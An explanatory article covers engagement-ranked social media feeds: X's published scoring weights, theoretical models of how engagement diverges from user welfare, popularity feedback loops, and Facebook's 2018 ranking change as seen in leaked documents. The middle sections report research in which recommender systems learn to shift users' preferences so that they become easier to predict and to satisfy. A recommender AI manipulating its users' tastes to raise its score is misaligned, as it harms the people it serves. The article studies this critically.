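# Engagement-Optimizing Recommender Systems and the Dispute over Their Harms

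## How engagement-ranked feeds work and what they are accused of

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a particular person from far more than anyone could look through. Shops use these systems to recommend products, and streaming services use them to recommend films. On social media, they fill the feed, the scrolling column of posts a user sees on opening the app. Early feeds were mostly chronological, showing posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Most large platforms now open on an engagement-ranked feed, which orders posts mainly by how much engagement each is likely to get from the user. Engagement means measurable reactions to a post, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time.

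Critics accuse these feeds of polarizing voters, drawing some viewers into extremism and damaging teenagers' mental health. Researchers have studied these accusations for more than a decade and still disagree about how far they are true, partly because they dispute the evidence and partly because they test different claims under the same name.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X the following year, published much of the code for its recommender system on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* and found an engagement-prediction system of the kind most major platforms use. The release also included the scoring formula, which no major platform had published before.

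When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system first gathers roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). A quick, crude model narrows this pool. A neural network called the "heavy ranker" then uses several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past reactions to estimate a separate probability for each action the user might take on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it, clicking through to the author's profile, or asking to see less like it.

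A weighted sum turns the list into one number:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. The system sorts posts by S, with some corrections. *Awesome Twitter Algo*, Brigadir and Boykis's annotated guide to the 2023 code, lists several. For example, a second post by the same author kept only 62.5% of its score, and the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two or four.

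The user then responds to the post or scrolls past it, and that becomes data for training the next version of the model. The model therefore learns from behaviour that its earlier predictions partly shaped. Because of this loop, Narayanan warns against assuming that a doubled score means a doubled audience. It is also impossible to tell from the code alone why a particular post reached a particular person, since that depends on trained models and private data that Twitter did not release.

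### A worked example

The 2023 weights included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose a feed ranks two posts for one user, counting only likes and replies for simplicity. One is a photograph of a friend's dog, with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. The other is a provocative claim about a local election, with a 5% chance of each.

- Dog photograph: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235
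- Election post: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.70

The election post scores three times as high, although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it. As Brigadir and Boykis point out, the formula does not distinguish a friendly conversation from a hostile one. The election post ranks higher whenever a reply counts for more than 3.75 times as much as a like, and in 2023 a reply counted for 27 times as much.

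The sum above leaves out the negative weights, which are large. Muting or blocking the author, or asking to see such posts less often, carried a weight of −74. A predicted 1% chance of one of those reactions would lower the election post's score by 0.74 and put it below the dog post. So the formula favours posts that people argue with over posts that they merely like, but only if the predicted chance of these negative reactions is very small.

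According to company documentation quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online explainer, Twitter's engineers first set the weights so that each kind of reaction contributed about equally to an average score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. Replies are much rarer than likes, so they needed a larger weight to contribute equally. The gap between 13.5 and 0.5 therefore doesn't measure how much more Twitter values a reply than a like. The dog photograph is fairly ordinary by that standard, but the election post is expected to get as many replies as likes, which is unusual and moves it up the ranking quickly.

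Researchers disagree about whether a reply is a sign of a quarrel. Li and Gao class replies as thoughtful engagement because replying takes reading and writing, while a like takes one tap. They compared tweets from the 2024 US election campaign that had drawn equal total engagement. Of the replies, retweets and quotes on tweets linking to low-credibility sites, 33.0% were replies, compared with 46.4% on tweets linking to high-credibility sites. This complicates the view that giving replies a high weight simply promotes bad content, although other researchers have tied replies to posts that users say they did not want.

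### What X's later releases changed

The reply weight has fallen twice. The table in Brigadir and Boykis still lists 27, the weight from the first days of the release, which Twitter soon halved.

X published its code a second time in January 2026. According to X, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) derived from its Grok model now predicted users' reactions, and the final score was still a weighted combination of those predictions. The release did not include the weights. In *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026), researchers complained that the release was little use to anyone trying to understand how X worked.

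Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reports in full the weights that became public on 13 August 2026: still 0.5 for a like and 1 for a repost, but 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. X added a note the next day explaining that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, and that this probability is on average more than a thousand times lower for a report than for a like. X was correcting readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

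*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's walk-through of the August code, adds that original posts get a reply weight of 20 when the poster and the user follow each other. The formula also now counts time spent looking at a post, at 0.004 per second. If the model's output is in plain seconds, an expected 25 seconds of looking adds as much as a 20% chance of a like. In 2023, Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of any term for viewing time, arguing that optimizing for it amplifies material people cannot help staring at.

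The two posts from the example would have scored as follows:

| Weights | Like | Reply | Dog photograph | Election post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published, 2023 | 0.5 | 27 | 0.37 | 1.375 |
| Revised, 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.235 | 0.70 |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.275 |
| August 2026, mutual follows | 0.5 | 20 | 0.30 | 1.025 |

When Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker in simulation and gave it the 2026 weights, the order of tweets barely changed, correlating with the old order at 0.995. They attribute this to the ranker adding up its weighted predictions, which lets enough predicted likes make up for missing replies whatever the weights. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 74.3% widened the gap in exposure in favour of low-credibility tweets. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes narrowed the gap. This is one simulation fitted to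 tweets from one election, but it is a reason not to expect much when a company announces that it has adjusted its weights.

X keeps adjusting these weights, so any finding about "the algorithm" should state the date it applies to. In early December 2026, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the latest code, listed a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Mick also found new labels that remove the points for replies from posts that solicit them, but could not confirm that X had activated this change.

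### Who delegates what

Delegated optimization means letting an automated system make choices on someone's behalf by optimizing for a measurable target. In a feed, both the company and its users delegate. The company cannot employ people to pick posts for hundreds of millions of users, so its engineers set the weights and let the model select each post. Users, who have no say in the weights, also leave the choice of what they see to the model, often without deciding to, because the app opens on the ranked feed.

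The company's aim, the system's target and the user's interest are different. The company wants people to keep coming back and advertisers to keep paying. Twitter publicly described its goal as "unregretted user minutes", and Brigadir and Boykis note that nobody outside the company knows how it measured them. The system has a narrower target, the score S. The user's interest is whatever would benefit that person, which no part of the formula measures.

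The link between engagement and users' interests rests on the assumption that people interact with content they value. *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (2020), a paper by Twitter researchers that accompanied a release of 160 million samples from the feed, uses this reasoning to treat engagement as a proxy for quality. Economists would call this relying on revealed preferences (what people appear to want, judging by their behaviour) rather than stated preferences (what they say they want when asked). The two often agree, but a woman might spend midnight arguing with a stranger about the election post and wish in the morning that she had never seen it. The system has then hit its target, and she is worse off. The company gets what it wants if she comes back the next night, but not if she closes her account after a year of such nights.

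### The charges in a form that evidence could settle

The charge that "social media is tearing us apart" is too vague to test in an experiment. Testing any charge requires a measurable outcome and something to compare it with.

Researchers usually measure polarization as affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Survey respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so someone who gives their own party 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50. The accusation is then that engagement-ranked feeds leave people with wider gaps than they would have had with chronological feeds. Whether people hold more extreme opinions on issues such as tax or immigration is a separate outcome, which can change independently of the gap.

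Critics accuse engagement-ranked feeds of radicalization, the movement of a person towards extremist views or communities. For this to happen, recommendations must lead people to extremist material they would not otherwise have found, and the material must then change what they believe or whom they associate with. Researchers can test whether recommendations lead to such material by using an audit, an outside check of what a feed shows, often run with automated accounts. Testing whether the material changes people requires human subjects, because automated accounts have no beliefs to change. Researchers also need a way to exclude viewers who already held extreme views and went looking for the material.

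Critics say social media increases depression, anxiety or self-harm among teenagers. The meaning of this claim depends on the alternative being compared, which could be no social media, an hour less of it each day, or the same apps with a different feed. A correlation between social media use and these problems would not prove the claim on its own, since unhappiness may lead teenagers to scroll more.

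### Platform effects and ranking effects

All three charges share that ambiguity about the comparison. The claim that social media causes a harm is about a platform effect, which is the difference between having the platform and not having it. The claim that engagement ranking causes the harm is about a ranking effect, which is the difference between an engagement-ranked feed and some other feed on the same platform. Either effect can exist without the other. A boy whose classmates torment him in a group chat, or who sleeps badly because his phone is beside the bed, may suffer harm from social media that ranking didn't cause. A platform could also do its users good overall, by keeping them in touch with friends, while its ranking did them harm that a chronological feed would have avoided.

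In a deactivation study, researchers pay randomly chosen people to leave a platform for a time. Participants give up the ranked feed along with messages, photographs, news and the time they spent on the platform, so the study measures the combined effect of all these, compared with whatever people did instead. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change the feed.

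Comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones is also difficult because people may find a chronological feed duller and leave sooner, so the experiment can change how long they spend on the platform as well as which posts they see. That lost time is part of the effect being measured if the accusation is that ranking keeps people hooked, but it makes the results harder to interpret if the accusation is that ranking selects nastier posts. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds also leaves friends, creators and politicians writing for the ranked feed everyone else still uses. It therefore cannot detect network-wide effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes, as it did when Facebook altered its ranking in 2018.

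The distinction also matters for remedies. Evidence of a platform effect may support an age limit or less time online, but it gives no reason to think a different ranking formula would help.

### Effect sizes and failure events

Researchers measure depression, loneliness and party feeling on different scales, so they compare results by converting them into standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation measures how widely people normally differ on an outcome, and an SD effect gives the change as a fraction of that spread. If people's party-warmth gaps have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. For an outcome with a bell-shaped spread, an effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th, and 0.5 SD would move them to the 69th.

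An effect of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) is small for one person but not necessarily for a country. If 10% of teenagers score above the cut-off for depression and every teenager's score worsens by 0.1 SD, nearly 12% will be above it. The average effect would also be 0.1 SD if one teenager in ten worsened by a full SD and the other nine did not change, so a small average effect can include a large effect on a minority. A study too small to detect an effect of 0.1 SD cannot rule it out.

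Effects of this size seldom produce a failure event, meaning a loss with a clear date, clear limits and a cause most observers agree on. The American brokerage Knight Capital had such an event on 1 August 2012, when its faulty trading software sent many unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $440 million in about 45 minutes.

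## Models of how maximizing engagement can depart from users' interests

Ranking by engagement would serve people well if they did online only what they would choose on reflection, and if their choices affected nobody else. Theorists have described several ways these conditions can fail: people can watch more than they want to, a recommender can change what they want, and a keen minority's likes and shares can reorder everyone's feed. Each argument rests on an assumption about behaviour that researchers can check.

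### Watching more than one wants

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and can close it only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The researchers take the reflective self's judgement as the user's real interest. The company sees only how many items the user viewed, which depends on both selves.

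Suppose a user values the time spent on each item at 0.3. Feed A offers items worth 1 each, and the user leaves after five on average. Feed B offers items worth only 0.1 each, but the user stays for 20 items.

- Feed A: 5 × (1 − 0.3) = +3.5
- Feed B: 20 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −4

Feed B gets four times the engagement but leaves the user worse off than if they had never opened the app. A company that compared the feeds by items viewed would choose B.

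In the full model, though, nobody would use feed B. The reflective self foresees how a visit will go and stays away if the total is negative, so B keeps an audience only if people misjudge it, for example by expecting better items than they get. A feed that people are right to open can still serve them badly. Let n be the number of items the user wants in a visit and m the number they go on to watch only because the impulsive self keeps going. If a wanted item has value v, an unwanted one has no value, and each costs c in time, then on average:

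engagement = n + m

net value = n(v − c) − mc

If each item has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, m equals p/(1 − p), so raising p from 50% to 90% takes m from one unwanted item to nine. If the company makes feed A more "moreish", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, until the user watches ten unwanted items after the five wanted ones, engagement triples to 15 and the net value falls from 3.5 to 0.5. The user still gains a little by opening the app. The company can raise m to about 11.7, where the net value reaches zero, but beyond that point the user quits. The company would therefore see engagement climb steadily until people abruptly deleted their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when moreishness is the only thing a company can vary, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

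The company in this model wants to make users happy, but it mistakenly treats their behaviour as a record of what they want. A browser extension that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would have the same problem if it learned only from clicks.

Engagement and welfare coincide or nearly coincide when little of the content is moreish and all of it has about the same value. A longer visit then means that the user found more of what they came for. If the content varies in value, engagement and welfare can diverge even when the impulsive self plays no part. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that would have answered their question. If the more moreish videos are also better, a moderate increase in moreishness helps the user before a larger one does harm.

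The argument depends on the impulsive self deciding whether to view the next item, which a company could test with prompts to take a break. Under the model, people who are merely hooked should leave when prompted, while those still enjoying themselves should continue. If prompts made no difference on a feed that users said they overused, the model would be wrong about that feed. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people how satisfied they were after short and long visits, and watching for changes that lengthen visits but reduce the number of visitors. Other researchers have asked users directly whether they want what their feeds show them. The model has more difficulty explaining why people who regret most of their visits keep coming back. That requires an additional factor, such as habit, misjudgement or having all their friends on the app.

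### Changing what people want

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users' tastes stay fixed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* that a system designed to maximize clicks does best by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable, because it is easier to find things that a predictable user will click on. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post, quotes the passage, calls the claim "pretty bold and surprising" and asks what supports it. The claim is hard to test partly because a recommender can make someone's clicks more predictable without changing their tastes. For example, if it shows a channel with 400 bicycle-repair videos to a cyclist who already wanted to fix her bicycle, she will probably click on many more videos.

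Russell's argument also combines two claims, that the incentive exists and that real systems act on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) separated them in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving away the unpredictable ones. Whether it learns to make users easier to predict depends on how engineers train it.

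One experiment used a toy news site in which users became more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top, and came back less often if the top article didn't interest them. Some drift in the audience was therefore certain, and the experiment tested whether a change in training would add to it. In one version, the recommender learned from each click. In the other, 20 copies learned side by side, and at intervals the program replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. This outer loop made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. A copy whose users had become more predictable scored better, so the program was more likely to duplicate it. Among equally accurate recommenders, the outer loop produced extra drift only above 60% accuracy.

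In simpler tests, ordinary short-sighted learners almost never exploited the incentive until Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop. The exception was one standard algorithm, which sacrificed present reward for future reward in three of five runs even though it was set to value only the immediate reward.

If a company tests several versions of a short-sighted ranker for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement, its ordinary product tests arguably act as an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues did not study that case, and choosing among a handful of versions selects much less strongly than a program that repeats the choice every ten steps.

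*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) compared a "myopic" recommender, which learned to maximize engagement with the next item, with a long-horizon recommender, which learned to maximize it over a whole series of items. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with particular tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to serve. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

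| Recommender | Engagement, given users' tastes at the time | Value of the same choices by users' initial tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but what users chose from it had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The myopic system also shifted tastes, though less. Adding the penalty reduced engagement somewhat and largely prevented the shift. The penalized system's result on the last score in the table is partly built in, because the system received credit for what that score measures.

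Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which manipulation would benefit the recommender, and that nobody had measured how much manipulation happens in practice. Their result depends on users' tastes changing in response to the feed, and on some tastes being easier to satisfy than others. If either condition is missing, a recommender gains nothing by trying to change users' tastes. A change in taste is also not necessarily harmful, since people can learn to like jazz and be glad they did. Carroll and colleagues therefore call initial tastes a very crude standard, and also compare users' tastes with what they would have become on a random feed.

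A direct test would randomly assign people to a long-horizon or a myopic feed for some months, then show everyone the same neutral feed. If Russell is right, people in the long-horizon group should have become easier to predict or should choose things they had earlier said they did not want. If a large enough trial found no difference between the groups, that would be strong evidence against his claim for the system tested.

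### Whether deployed systems plan ahead

The usual reply to Russell is that real rankers don't choose posts for their long-term effects on users. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), most social platforms rank mainly by a weighted average of predicted reactions, as X does. Such a ranker doesn't score a post higher for making the user easier to please next month. It may still change people, as the myopic recommender did in simulation, but only as a by-product.

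The reply is weaker than it used to be because some companies now train for longer horizons. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a series of actions. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform. Compared with a one-step ranker, a system trained on whole sessions increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trained a system on the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator, and tested it on 20% of its users in late 2024. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which the company considers a large gain at its scale.

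Pinterest has also trained its recommender systems to account for users' later behavior. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a ranker trained to predict whether people would return to a saved post within a day or a week. Pinterest tested it from April to June 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, and clicks on revisited posts rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. The ranker uses a longer time horizon than one trained on immediate clicks, but it predicts reactions to individual posts and does not plan a sequence of them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a later system for Pinterest's home feed that gives credit for what users do afterwards. It raised engagement in three- to four-week tests on 1.5% of traffic.

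Carroll and colleagues cite earlier reinforcement learning work at YouTube and Meta, so the largest companies have at least tried the approach. It is much less clear how much the current feeds of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram depend on it. The published gains don't show whether Russell's claim is true, because people would watch more and return more often whether a system had served them better or had changed them to be easier to serve.

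In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, training a ranker over a long horizon partly remedies unwanted viewing. People stop opening an app that leaves them worse off, so training on return visits rewards the ranker for limiting such viewing. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a long horizon rewards the recommender for changing users' tastes. A company that says it now optimizes for the long term may therefore have reduced the first problem and increased the second.

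### Feedback through popularity

Both of those arguments would hold even if a platform had only one user, but on a real platform each person's reactions also affect what others see. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, judge the evidence for the three older ideas to be mixed and propose feedback loops as a better concept. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, give the most detailed model of one such loop.

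Their users want to learn about some unknown fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each begins with a private impression of it, and these impressions cluster around the truth. So do the news items on offer. The process then runs as follows:

1. A user sees a ranked list and can tell which side each item is on, but not how extreme it is.
2. The user clicks one item. Most users prefer their own side, and items near the top get more clicks.
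3. After reading, the user may "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it, but only if it is close to their own view. Users with more extreme views are more likely to highlight.
4. The item gains one point of popularity for the click and a further η points for a highlight. The platform re-ranks the list by popularity and shows it to the next user.

When η is zero, clicks gather around the truth. As η rises, the items that extreme users highlight move up the list and moderate users start to click on them, so clicks gather around two peaks on either side of the truth. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. Engagement also rose, as did polarization, which in this model means the gap between what the two sides read, from 1.8 to 2.8. Germano and colleagues call this "crowding out the truth". The effect requires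 no bias in the supply of news and no intention to promote extremes. Giving each side a more personalized list widens the gap further but has little effect on accuracy.

This result depends on the assumption that users with extreme views highlight more than others do. If all users are equally likely to highlight, the result reverses. People near the truth outnumber the rest, so giving highlights more weight moves accurate, moderate items up the list, and both engagement and the quality of information improve. Germano and colleagues think this is the usual situation for sport and entertainment. They point to data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, whose shares of political news were concentrated at the two ends of the political spectrum, while their shares of softer news were not. Evidence that moderates share political posts as readily as partisans do would remove the basis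 for the result.

For political news, Germano and colleagues propose an "engagement tax" that charges the platform τ for each highlight. The tax makes highlights less profitable, so the platform should give them less weight, and regulators would not have to judge what is true. In the basic model, however, the response would be abrupt. Every user clicks exactly one item, so the weight cannot change the number of clicks, and the platform's profit is a constant plus (1 − τ) times the number of highlights. The platform therefore changes nothing if τ is below 1, because more highlights still raise its profit, and cuts the weight to zero if τ is above 1, because each highlight then loses money. A gradual response would need something the basic model leaves out, such as users who click less when the list fills with extreme items. Germano and colleagues also warn that a platform might make up for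 the tax by personalizing more.

### Survey evidence on Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook introduced its "Meaningful Social Interactions" update, which gave shares, comments and reactions more weight. The model represents this change as a rise in η. Germano and colleagues looked for the update's effects in surveys using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one.

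The Italian data come from Ipsos polls conducted between June 2017 and June 2018. After the update, people who used the internet to form political opinions became 4.6 percentage points (about 0.1 standard deviations) more likely, relative to other people, to place themselves outside the moderate centre. The average before the update was 36%. Their affective polarization also rose by 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57. This is a rise of about 0.12 standard deviations, although the figure in the paper's text is around 0.9.

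In the United States, Germano and colleagues used six Pew surveys from 2016 to 2019 to compare Facebook users with users of other social media. Facebook users became 7.2 percentage points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations from an average of 19%. Estimates with fewer controls were 4.4 and 5.1 points.

These estimates fit the model, but they are weak evidence that the ranking change was the cause. The Italian polls have no data on Facebook use, so internet use stands in for it. The two Italian groups began to diverge in the third month after the update, and Italy held a general election on 4 March. Leaving out the months before the election made the estimates larger, but the election's aftermath may still have affected people who follow politics online differently from others. The American surveys identify Facebook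 users, but they are too few and too irregularly spaced to show convincingly that the groups were moving in parallel before the update.

### Experiments on a live ranking

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested the loop on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Germano and Gómez co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check.

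In May and June 2025, researchers showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten articles about the same event, each labelled with its political side. Participants clicked one article and said whether they would like or share it. They did this for gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. People at the two political extremes said they would like or share what they read about half the time, compared with 30–40% of the time for everyone else. This supports the key assumption that people with more extreme views are more likely to like or share articles, but the difference is much smaller than in Germano and colleagues' formula, in which people at the exact centre never do so. An article's position in the list also had a mild effect, with each move up one place making a click about 9% more likely.

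D'Ignazi and colleagues then recruited 1,534 people to use lists of articles that updated as participants interacted with them. Some participants saw a shared list ranked only by clicks. Others saw separate lists for left, centre and right, in which a highlight had 100 times the weight of a click. With the separate lists, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist ones, while centrist participants barely changed. Centrist articles ranked 2.4 out of ten on average on the shared list, but fell to 3.9 on the left's list and 5.5 on the right's.

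The loop therefore occurs with real people, at least when a highlight counts for this much and participants must click something. It is less clear how much personalization and the reward for highlights each contributed, because the experiment switched them on together. In the team's simulations personalization had the stronger effect, whereas the argument for an engagement tax rests on the weight given to highlights. Each combination of topic and ranking method also had only three independent runs. Clicks within a run influence one another, so the tests on individual clicks may overstate certainty, and three runs are too few for a significance test that compares whole runs. Grouping clicks into blocks of 10 to 50 did give the same pattern of significant results. An experiment that varied only the weight on highlights, over many more runs, would be a fairer test of the theory. D'Ignazi and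 colleagues measured what people clicked on but did not test whether their opinions changed.

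## What the companies' own research recorded

Outside researchers had to infer the effects of Facebook's 2018 ranking change from opinion surveys, but the company could change the feeds of randomly chosen users, compare those users with everyone else and link the results to years of data on their behaviour. Very little of its research is public. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021, and documents that plaintiffs obtained by suing the company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021.

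### Why Facebook changed its ranking in 2018

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the "Meaningful Social Interactions" (MSI) change as a sacrifice because he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Research had linked passive viewing, particularly of video, to lower well-being, so the feed would favour interaction between friends and family.

In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second reason for the plan in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less of their own material, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. According to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company put the plan together quickly that December. One employee gave both reasons in a training video, saying that the company had an ethical duty not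 to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

Under the new point system, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment or a reshare with text earned up to 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how close the two people were. KEYT reported that Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and that respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

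Facebook gave an emoji five points because it reasoned that choosing one took an extra step and so showed a stronger feeling than a like, according to Nieman Lab (2021). One of the emojis was an angry face. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that a staff member warned before the MSI launch that the weighting could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones.

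Facebook counted a heart or an angry face as five likes and a long comment as 30, whether the comment was friendly or hostile. Leaving out the multipliers, a wedding photograph with 60 likes and ten hearts would score 60 + 50 = 110, while a post about abortion with ten likes, ten angry faces and eight long comments would score 10 + 50 + 240 = 300. The abortion post would score higher because of its comments. Twitter's 2023 formula treated replies in much the same way.

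### What staff saw afterwards

The change partly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users told the company's data scientists in repeated surveys that summer that their feeds had become worse.

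Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn that its most divisive posts were doing best. He cited a list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial grievance, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously. They wrote in their memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

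In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what political parties in Europe had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

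These reports are valuable because they describe a network-wide effect, which an experiment on a few thousand feeds would miss. The model of Germano and colleagues also leaves it out, because it holds the supply of articles fixed, whereas the Polish party changed what it supplied. But the 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and the team had a reason to blame the algorithm for going negative. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages over the 15 months after the Catalan independence clashes of autumn 2017. The clashes could explain that rise even if the ranking had no effect.

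### The reversals

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the trouble to "downstream MSI", a boost for posts predicted to draw comments and shares as people successively reshared them. Early tests showed that reducing the boost for civic and health posts cut the spread of false material, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed going further. She wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

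By September 2020 an emoji reaction earned between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The angry face had fallen to zero, and *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* notes that this had no effect on engagement. It may not have changed the order of posts much either. In the example above, with hearts at two points and comments unchanged, the wedding would score 80 and the abortion post 250. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

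Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook employed a team to limit the damage. He also said that for subjects such as politics the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. But the data scientists had claimed only that the ranking rewarded angry posts and that publishers and parties had noticed. The memos support that claim well, but they do not measure whether voters came to dislike each other more.

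### Extremist groups and the "Carol" account

The best-known internal figure on radicalization is from a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, which Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman described in The Wall Street Journal in 2020. According to Lee, 64% of all joins to extremist groups came through the company's recommendation tools, mainly the features that suggested groups. Some of these people would have found the same groups through a search or a friend, so the share of joins that the recommendations caused is probably lower. Joining a group also does not show that a person's beliefs changed.

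In July 2019 another Facebook researcher ran a small audit called "Carol's Journey to QAnon", after the conspiracy theory that a secret ring of child abusers controls American politics. The test accounts followed a few mainstream conservative pages, such as those of Fox News and Donald Trump. VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* reports that Facebook's page recommendations turned towards polarizing material within one day, and The Markup reports that they turned towards conspiracy theories within two. The researcher had the Carol account engage with Facebook's suggestions, and within days Facebook showed it only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*.

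The Carol account shows what the system would offer a new conservative user who kept accepting its recommendations. A real user might have ignored the first conspiracy page and seen fewer afterwards. Facebook, unlike any outside auditor, had the records to find out how many real users with similar starting points followed the same path.

### Instagram's surveys of teenagers

"We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls" was the heading of an internal slide from 2019, and it became the most quoted line of the 2021 leak. The survey behind it worked like this:

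1. Instagram users in six countries answered six yes-or-no questions, chosen at random from a longer list, about whether they had had a given problem in the past 30 days. The problem could have arisen anywhere.
2. Anyone who said yes to at least one received follow-up questions about one of those problems.
3. The follow-up asked whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had had no impact.

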